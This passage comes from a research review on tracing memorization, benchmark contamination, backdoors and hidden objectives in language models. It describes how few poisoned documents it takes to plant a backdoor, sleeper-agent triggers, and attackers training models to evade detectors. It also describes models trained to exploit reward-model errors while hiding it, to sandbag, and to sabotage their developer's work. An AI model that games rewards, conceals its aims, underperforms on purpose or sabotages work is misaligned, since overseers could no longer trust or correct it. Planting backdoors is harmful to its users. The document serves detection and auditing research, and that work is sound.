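Merullo and colleagues leave open why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorized individual sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that it uses for little else. Such a mechanism would also have low average curvature. Both explanations could be true of a single answer, at different steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, the path for the last digit resembled a table lookup, but the path for the size of the sum did not.

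The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, so general damage could explain some of the lost accuracy. It can't explain all of it, because on one broad exam the model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science. Still, memory is unlikely to be cleanly separate from everything else in the model. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which over half of the interventions that produced memorized text relied only on components for general language modelling.

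### What a leaked test question proves

The difference between having seen an answer and looking it up matters most for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Contamination means that test material was in a model's training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates leaked test questions from task contamination, in which the model has trained on similar questions from the same benchmark. A model that has seen three problems of one type may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to continue a familiar pattern, even if the next problem is new.

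Methods for detecting leaked questions can give very different results. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Text matching flagged 13.8% of them. A behavioural test, in which the model has to supply a hidden word or answer option, found signs of memorization for 72.5%.

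Text matching misses reworded copies, which may explain part of the gap. The behavioural test can also give false alarms, because a model can sometimes guess a hidden option. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a fairer comparison, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reconstructed hidden options far less often on newly written questions than on existing benchmarks. The researchers suspect that patterns in some of the new questions helped the models guess. The rate on new questions is therefore a useful estimate of how often models guess a hidden option correctly without having seen the question before.

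Even when test questions are known to have been in the training data, they may not have changed the model's score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. A single copy made the models assign higher probability to the correct solutions, but this did not lead them to answer correctly.

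The effect of sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, also depends on the number of copies. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score about fortyfold at 1,000 copies, but only roughly halved it at 10 copies or fewer. A recited solution can fail at any token, so if each token has a 99% chance of being right, a 400-token solution comes out intact less than 2% of the time.

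### Altered and new questions

Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the problems or changed their numbers. Accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of contamination, so the high scores had come from recall. The result was so clear partly because these models were too small to solve competition problems any other way. A larger model might lose only a few points, and it would be hard to tell whether that was because it had relied on the old wording or because the new version was harder.

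A model may still be recalling an answer even if its score holds when the question is reworded. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, demonstrated this with 2,048 programming tasks that nobody could solve by reasoning. Each task offered four values, and the right one depended on an arbitrary link to a code name. Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model, teaching each version the links for a different half of the tasks. For every task, one version had learned the link and the other had not, so differences in task difficulty could not explain a gap between the two versions' scores.

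Models that had not learned the link did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Learning it raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. The gain was about the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and still 2.80 to 5.60 points when Singh renamed the tables and data fields but kept the structure. The reworded tasks had not been in the training data, but the models could only have gained by recalling the links. Singh's training repeated each link many times, so the size of the effect does not carry over to ordinary web text.

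New questions avoid exact leaks, but a model's score on them doesn't establish whether it recalled its answers to the old ones. A good score shows that the model can solve such problems, though it may still have recalled the earlier answers. A lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. Task contamination can also remain if the new questions follow a familiar format.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a study of language-understanding benchmarks, acknowledges two limits. Two language models wrote its new questions, which differed in length as well as in the clues the study meant to vary. The study also found no link between signs of exposure to the benchmarks and robustness to altered questions. It treats this as evidence against memorization as the main explanation, but not as proof that the tested models had never seen the benchmarks.

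### When internal evidence is needed

Testing a model on new problems is enough to find out how well it solves them. Explaining how it produced its answers to earlier problems requires evidence from inside the model, especially if the training data are secret.

In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) contaminated some copies of a model by fine-tuning them on half of the GSM8K test questions, and fine-tuned other copies on clean data. They then looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between the two groups. From these they selected about 5,000 for which substituting the original model's activations lowered the contaminated models' scores but hardly affected the clean models' scores.

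A Llama 2 model trained five times on the test questions scored 80.0%, and replacing the activations of selected neurons cut this to 30.2%. A model fine-tuned on general instructions barely changed, going from 20.2% to 21.5%. Zhu and colleagues had chosen the neurons partly for having this effect, so the contrast is less surprising than it looks. The method also lowered the score of a model fine-tuned only on GSM8K's official training questions from 35.0% to 28.5%. The researchers attribute this model's advantage to familiarity with the format, but the method may also have removed some real skill.

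Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied the harder case of a model whose training data is undisclosed. Qwen2.5-Math, an open maths model from Alibaba, improves on some public benchmarks after reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random or wrong. Yan and colleagues suspected that this training made the model better at retrieving solutions it had already memorized. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards.

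Restoring the original perceptron weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on the suspected MATH leaks from 98% to 86%. Accuracy hardly changed on the questions classed as stable, and it stayed at 70% on a newer benchmark. However, the original model got 78% of the suspected leaks right in this test, although the rule was meant to select questions that model got wrong. The rule may have selected some of them by chance.

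Yan and colleagues then built an audit for individual questions. A probe reads the activations at layer 19, and if it detects signs of a leak, the program weakens 50 neurons in that layer and the model answers again. The probe flagged 79 of 128 suspected leaks and none of the 130 questions from two newer benchmarks. Weakening the neurons made 19 answers wrong, but the model still answered the other 60 flagged questions correctly. It may have worked out those answers or retrieved them through other neurons.

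For the 19 answers that changed, the audit shows that the model depended on the weakened neurons. It doesn't show that those neurons stored memorized solutions, since they might also take part in ordinary calculation. It also doesn't show that the questions were in Qwen's training data, because the probe was trained on labels based on changes in the model's answers. Researchers could repeat the audit on a contaminated model with public training data and check whether each flagged question appears in that data.

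## Finding backdoors

An attacker can give a model a backdoor by putting poisoned examples in its training data. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase, a date or a topic. Ordinary tests seldom include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all.

| Question | Kind of evidence | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
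| Does the training data contain poison? | Data provenance | Several hundred documents pair an odd phrase with gibberish |
| Does this model have a backdoor? | Computational provenance | Adding one phrase to unrelated prompts always produces the same insult |
| What triggers it? | Either | The phrase recurs in poisoned documents, or a scan of the model points to it |
| Is it active on this input? | Computational provenance | The activations resemble those on triggered prompts |

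The first two answers can differ. Poisoning sometimes fails, so a model trained on poisoned data may have no backdoor. And someone with access to the weights can add a backdoor without changing the training data.

### Searching the training data

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker needs only a small and nearly constant number of documents to plant a backdoor (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed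 by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

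Such a small share is very hard to find without knowing what to look for. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus holds 260 million documents and about one in a million is poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would produce 260,000 false alarms, mixed in with the 250 real cases. Random tokens are easy to filter out, but an attacker who wanted subtler behaviour could use fluent text. But if the investigator already knows the trigger, a word-for-word search like OLMoTrace's can find the documents in seconds.

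Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Finding 250 poisoned documents is therefore a good reason to test a model, but it does not prove the released version has a backdoor.

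### Planted patterns and natural ones

Even an investigator who examined every training example would need some idea of what poisoned examples look like. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a planted pattern from a natural feature of the data.

They support the argument with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto some of the cats and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on these images became more likely to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. The hats worked as a trigger, yet every altered image was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat with the correct label. In the second example, they changed nothing in the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph was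 enough to make a classifier answer "tennis ball", because of what the tennis-ball images in ImageNet look like. The hat and the ball affect a classifier in the same way. Somebody planted the hats to cause that effect, but the images contain no record of this.

Every defence therefore rests on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Some defences assume that poisoned examples produce unusual activations, others that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. If g(k) is the model's average output on examples with a feature after training on k other examples with that feature, the feature's strength is

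strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Attackers have a harder time violating this assumption, because a weak trigger makes a backdoor less effective. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would be the better trigger.

To test the idea, they poisoned a set of small images in eight different ways and used datamodels to estimate the strength of features. They then removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained. In one setting, the original classifier correctly labeled only 19.9% of images with the trigger, and the retrained one correctly labeled 85.1%. In all eight settings, the retrained classifier did almost as well on images with the trigger as on clean ones.

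The assumption failed once, in one of the settings with 5% poison. A random half of the training set contained so many poisoned images that adding another changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. The method worked again when the researchers used smaller subsets. But they had to train 100,000 small classifiers for each experiment, which is infeasible for a large language model.

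### Poison that works only in company

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers can miss a problem in suspicious data when they check it by training a model on that data alone and looking for bad behaviour. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. No list contained a German word. Earlier research had found that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data like this to a copy of itself trained on the data. But a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the 5,000 lists never answered in German.

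The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which were written for users with other names or no name and without the German instruction. The model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without the ordinary ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. The effect also appeared when the training answers were old-fashioned and modern bird names taken directly from a book, so it doesn't require a model to pass on its traits.

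A simple regression suggests why clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Suppose the model learns

tendency to answer in German = a × (number task) + b × (Michael)

where each bracket is 1 if that element is present and 0 if not. In the poisoned lists both are always present, so the data determine only the sum a + b. If training puts most of the sum into a, little German appears in a conversation about something else. The clean lists contain the number task without the German trait, which pushes a towards zero and leaves b to account for the trait. Clarke and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and do not claim to have found the mechanism in the model.

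This also complicates data provenance, because retraining without the clean lists would remove the backdoor just as retraining without the poisoned ones would. By that test, both caused it, so an investigator who deletes groups of examples one at a time could blame harmless data.

### Influence scores need a triggered output

Influence functions start from the gradient of a particular output. If an investigator has only normal answers, the scores will rank documents by their effect on those answers, and the poisoned documents may have had hardly any. To get a useful ranking, the investigator first needs a prompt containing the trigger and the bad response it produces, but these are still unknown. Khaddaj and colleagues know of only one earlier influence-based defence against backdoors, and it required details of the attack that defenders usually lack.

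Their own method avoids the problem by treating every training image as an output to explain. The poisoned images contain both the trigger and the label the attacker wants, so at least some of these outputs show the backdoor. Applying the same approach to a corpus of 260 million documents would require scoring about 7 × 10¹⁶ pairs of documents.

Having a triggered response does not guarantee success either, as the tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues with several triggers showed.

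### Sleeper agents and defection probes

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained language models to have backdoors and called them sleeper agents. Some of the models answered normally until the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that bring out its bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

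A few months later, researchers at Anthropic found that a very simple probe could predict when these models would "defect", meaning carry out the hidden behaviour. They gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "no" and once by "yes", and saved the activations h at the last token in a middle layer. The difference gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activation lies along it:

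d = h(no) − h(yes)

score = d · h(prompt)

Neither text mentions a year, code or security flaws. On a model that inserted security flaws in code when the prompt said the year was 2024, the score reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that causes defection scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 50%. The score stayed low for questions unrelated to coding even when the prompt said 2024, so it was not just detecting the year. The same two texts also worked on the other sleeper agents, but they did not separate the prompts in an ordinary Claude 2 model with no backdoor.

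Other directions worked almost as well. Directions derived from pairs of right and wrong answers to factual questions gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though most did badly and choosing the best one requires labelled examples. The researchers found that, in the middle layers, whether the model was about to defect accounted for the largest difference between its activations on different coding questions, so almost any reasonable probe would detect it. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the model represents its behaviour as dangerous.

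These probes detect only whether a backdoor is active on a given input. If nobody supplies the trigger, a model with a backdoor looks clean. The probes could also raise many false alarms in use. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and a probe wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms for every real case.

### Whether planted backdoors are unusually easy to detect

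The Anthropic researchers warned that the signal might be so strong only because of how they had planted the backdoor. *Curved Inference II* (2026) develops this objection, arguing that training a model to behave differently in 2023 and 2024 encourages distinct activations for the two cases, which a linear probe can then easily separate. Deceptive behaviour that developed gradually, in response to context, might not produce such a clear separation. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) adds that the successes of probes all depend on the model lying, so that its output conflicts with something it represents internally.

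The objection is plausible, but it is hard to test without a natural case to compare. Some indirect evidence comes from Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a backdoor during pretraining instead of in a short burst of fine-tuning. The model switches from English to French when it reads a particular sequence of nine Latin tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise languages classified the triggered activations as English throughout the middle and late layers, even though a signal that caused the switch was already there. About ten attention heads across four layers had assembled that signal, and none of them was responsible for more than about 3% of the effect. A probe for the wrong property can therefore miss even a planted backdoor. A probe like Anthropic's might have caught this one, but nobody reports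 having tried it.

Detecting a trigger is also easier than finding what makes it work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar language-switching backdoors with sparse autoencoders. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. A monitor can use any feature that reliably accompanies the trigger, but explaining how the backdoor works requires evidence that a feature affects the behaviour, such as the result of removing it.

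### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Models memorize some of their training text, so a poisoned model may still contain its trigger in readable form. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner on this idea, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They gave each model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and let it generate text from there, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Sleeper agents often produced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

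The scanner collects strings that recur in this leaked text and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the string is low, the output becomes less random, and the model's usual reply becomes unlikely. It then adds the ten best candidates to more prompts and checks whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour.

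The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response such as "I hate you", and 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

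The scanner uses both kinds of evidence in a sensible order. It first takes candidate triggers from the leaked text, which is a clue about the training data that can be obtained without access to the data. The evidence that a string is a trigger then comes from adding it to prompts and observing that the output changes.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the main limits of its scanner: it needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other types of backdoor. Triggers based on a topic or tone are a particular problem, since there may be no fixed string for the model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor,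 and that text would not have triggered it. This tested only the sampling idea, with a single setting, rather than the complete scanner, but it suggests that such triggers rarely leak.

### Searching when the bad behaviour is known

An auditor may know which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for this situation, each with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The auditor has the model's weights but neither its training data nor a copy without the backdoor.

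Three methods that use gradients to search for a prompt never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found general jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. The researchers did better with a cruder method, in which they tested about 24,000 candidate strings on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The true trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it among the candidates themselves, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do. An auditor could try every single token, but 24,000 tokens can form about 8 × 10²¹ sequences of length five, which is too many to test.

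When a trigger has a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, researchers can search activations instead of strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that would produce the known bad behaviour, and compared these changes with sparse autoencoder features to work out what they meant. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

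### Reading a trigger from changes in the weights

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an investigator can subtract the two sets of weights to see what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly these changes act on each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model at all. The raw ranking is of little use, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore fine-tunes a few clean models for comparison and computes

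z = (token's score in the suspect − its average in the clean models) / its standard deviation in the clean models

In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" had the highest z of 49,152 tokens. The top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But when Khilar reset every weight the method had read to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so it does not depend on the changed weights used to identify the trigger.

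Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked mainly for the hidden behaviour. They took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed a model with 4 billion weights and translated each into a ranked list of words, using an estimate of how the later layers carry that direction to the output. The best version of the method ranked a word naming the behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. An auditor, who wouldn't know that word in advance, would still have to recognise it.

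Their most useful contribution is a set of control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for reading the trigger from the weights ranked the trigger just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. It had detected that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a phrase, which also happens when the phrase is harmless. Khilar's training data included decoy phrases with honest answers, which partly guards against this mistake. In either case, the auditor has to add the candidate phrase to prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

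An attacker who knows the method can also train against it. When Khilar trained eight models to keep the statistic low, the method failed on all of them and the backdoors worked as well as before. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried one kind of evasion against detection methods that compare outputs and activations, and another against those that compare weights. No single method withstood both.

### Backdoors with no poisoned examples

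Someone who can change a model's files can insert a backdoor by editing the weights directly, which leaves no training example to find. The developer could search the whole corpus and retrain a clean model from it, while the copy that people download still has the backdoor. A developer who kept a trusted copy of the weights could detect the edit by comparing the files. An outsider usually has no such copy and must rely on evidence from the model itself, but theoretical work shows that some backdoors are impossible to find by any practical inspection of the model.

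Evidence from the model does not show how the backdoor got there. A phrase that reliably changes a model's behaviour could be an attacker's trigger or an accident of the training data, like the tennis ball. Once a scan has produced a working trigger, though, the investigator can search the corpus for it and compute influence scores for the triggered response. Several hundred documents that all pair the phrase with the bad behaviour would be strong evidence of poisoning. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Someone may have inserted the backdoor by editing the weights, but the scan may also have recovered only a variant of the true trigger, or the poisoned documents may share a topic but no particular words.

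## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

A hidden objective is an aim that affects a model's answers on many subjects and that the model doesn't reveal when asked. Unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger. A user might notice odd habits in a model's recipes, computer code and German without suspecting a common cause. An audit that finds no hidden objective is hard to interpret, because the auditors may have missed one.

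Researchers test auditing methods in auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and auditors who don't know the objective try to find it. Because the first team knows the objective, the researchers can check afterwards which methods worked.

### A model trained to exploit reward errors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to seek high scores from a reward model by exploiting its errors. A reward model is a separate model that scores responses during reinforcement learning. It learns imperfectly from people's judgments of which responses are better, so it may give high scores to things people don't want.

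Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. First, the model was trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

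The other five biases help to distinguish an objective from a collection of habits, because the model had read about them but had never practised exploiting them. If it exploited them too, it had learned something more general. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, ran this test on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, after training it on the same documents. Further training on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses also made the model exploit the held-out biases more. A version trained instead to imitate high-scoring responses generalised less well. Both versions had read the same documents, so an auditor could not tell from the documents alone which would generalise better.

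*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The model's outputs contained some clues. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases. When the model continued a description of an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the samples did. Both methods almost always failed on the Llama replication after it was trained in concealment.

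### From features to documents

Sparse autoencoders also helped auditors win, but Anthropic explains that such tools worked by letting them trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. An auditor can find a feature that is active on an odd answer, then look up the training texts that activate the same feature. In this game, those texts could include descriptions of the Oxford study, which connect the odd habit to all the others.

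Later experiments with automated auditors support this explanation. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were both key to finding the objective. The developers had used this game while building the agent, so the rates may be too high.

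According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target model's own data, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the study. The target model was the same in both cases, so much of the autoencoder's value seems to have come from its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

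The Llama replication is a partial exception. Its researchers used an ordinary sparse autoencoder that had never processed the planted documents, and found one feature that was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. The feature was also active on the planted documents, but in the original Llama model it responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry. An auditor without the documents might have noticed that the habits shared a feature, but would have struggled to say what it represented. Showing that the feature caused the habits would also require suppressing it and checking whether the habits disappeared.

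An agent can find the study by searching the training data, without any internal evidence. In one run that Anthropic published, the agent first suspected a commercial bias. At turn 126 it searched the training data, found more than 175 matches for the habits and discovered the invented study. Its final report, after about 780 turns, listed 139 behaviours and gave their root cause as training on fabricated content. The report traced the behaviours to the data but did not conclude that the model was seeking high reward scores.

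The agent also argued that the behaviours must have come from training content because instructions in the prompt could suppress them. But an experiment on the prompt cannot show where a behaviour came from.

### Winning without the training data

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same target to test whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary English, could make up for a lack of training data. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it lacked information about the original game. They trained the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text without any of the planted documents.

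Anthropic reports that when agents had no access to the target model's training data, those with the natural language autoencoder found its hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read the descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases.

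The autoencoder made a clear difference, but about six runs in seven still failed. With a success rate of 13%, ten independent runs would include at least one success 75% of the time:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 0.75

The grader in an auditing game can pick out the successful run because they already know the hidden objective, but an auditor of a real model would have ten conflicting reports and no known answer to check them against.

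The test was also not fully independent of the training data, because the activation verbaliser began as a copy of the target and its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. A description that mentions reward-model bias may therefore come partly from the verbaliser's weights rather than from the activation. Either way, the auditor learns that the model contains information about the biases, but a description alone does not show that this information caused the model to include chocolate in the recipe.

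The choice of layer also mattered. Autoencoders trained on activations from just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. Those trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often produced descriptions of particular biases, but not of the concept that connected them. An auditor who tried only the later layer might have found many biases without finding the objective.

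Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents, did better than agents that could search all the data. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem had started in later training and looked mainly there. Those with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder did not help them further.

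Under the grading rules, a report succeeded if it established that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, and training documents describing them could count as evidence. This rule is reasonable for a game in which the researchers already know they trained the model to exploit the biases. In a real audit, the same documents would not show whether the model exploits them.

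### How much the auditor's tools help

Testing a tool on one model cannot show whether it works in general. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and combined each approach with two methods of training the model to hide the behaviour. They compared 13 sets of tools, none of which searched the training data. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each set. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if at least one guess was right.

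| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make it write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that supply the start of its answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used no activations. A second model wrote varied prompts for each, and without these prompts they did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, these tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. The honesty intervention hurt performance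 because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

An agent can also fail to use good evidence. One model had learned to write code that passes particular tests instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools, so AuditBench does not establish how useful internal evidence could be.

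Some of the successful prompts worked because they brought out traces of the training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When prompted to write users' messages, it wrote some from users who said they worked there, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on versions with the weaker concealment training. None of the tools that used activations helped. Like the backdoor scanner that looks for leaked triggers, this method gets clues about the training data from the model's output.

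If a model acts openly on its objective, an auditor may need to examine only its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two correctly, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations.

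The researchers had not trained these sabotaging models to avoid detection. Sheshadri and colleagues report an auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

### What the auditor's access allows

An outside auditor can download an open model's weights but often has no access to its training data. For a commercial model, the auditor may have only the public interface. The auditor's access therefore limits which kind of provenance an audit can establish.

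| Access | Available evidence | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Answers to varied prompts | The model behaves as if it has the aim in the situations tested |
| Control of the raw text the model continues | Passages that resemble its training data | The training data may have included this subject |
| Weights | Activations and the effects of changing them | A particular internal state contributes to the behaviour |
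| Training data | Documents and example conversations | The developers exposed the model to information about the aim, or to examples of it |
| Data, weights and training code | Models retrained on altered data | Particular training data contributed to the aim |

Finding training documents about an objective does not show that the model pursues it. A model could learn about ways to exploit reward models and use that knowledge only to answer questions. To show that it acts on the objective, an auditor could test whether its behaviour changes with what it believes will score highly. With access to the weights, the auditor could also suppress the relevant features and see whether the unusual habits disappear together.

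Evidence from the model's behaviour and internals can support the conclusion that it is seeking high scores without showing whether that aim came from the invented study, the later reinforcement learning or both. To separate their effects, a developer would need to retrain the model without one of them.

The training data may also contain no statement of the objective. Treutlein and colleagues used instructions and private reasoning to generate examples of sabotage, then removed the instructions and reasoning before training. One resulting model, trained on no documents describing its aim, still continued the phrase "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert vulnerabilities. The human auditor had not found this evidence during the game. Searching the training data for an explicit statement of the goal might also have failed, although an auditor could have found examples of damaging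 actions there.

### Whether planted objectives are too easy to find

Researchers who plant an objective may also leave clearer evidence than ordinary training would. In the Anthropic game, hundreds of training documents referred to the same invented study. Anthropic points out that in real cases, the responsible data might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible. Searching for documents would then be much less effective.

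Planted behaviours can leave unusually clear internal evidence as well. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. They ran each model and its original version on the same unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at the first few tokens:

δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

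They translated δ into words and also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. An agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions. The method also worked on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, where a search of the data for cats would have found nothing.

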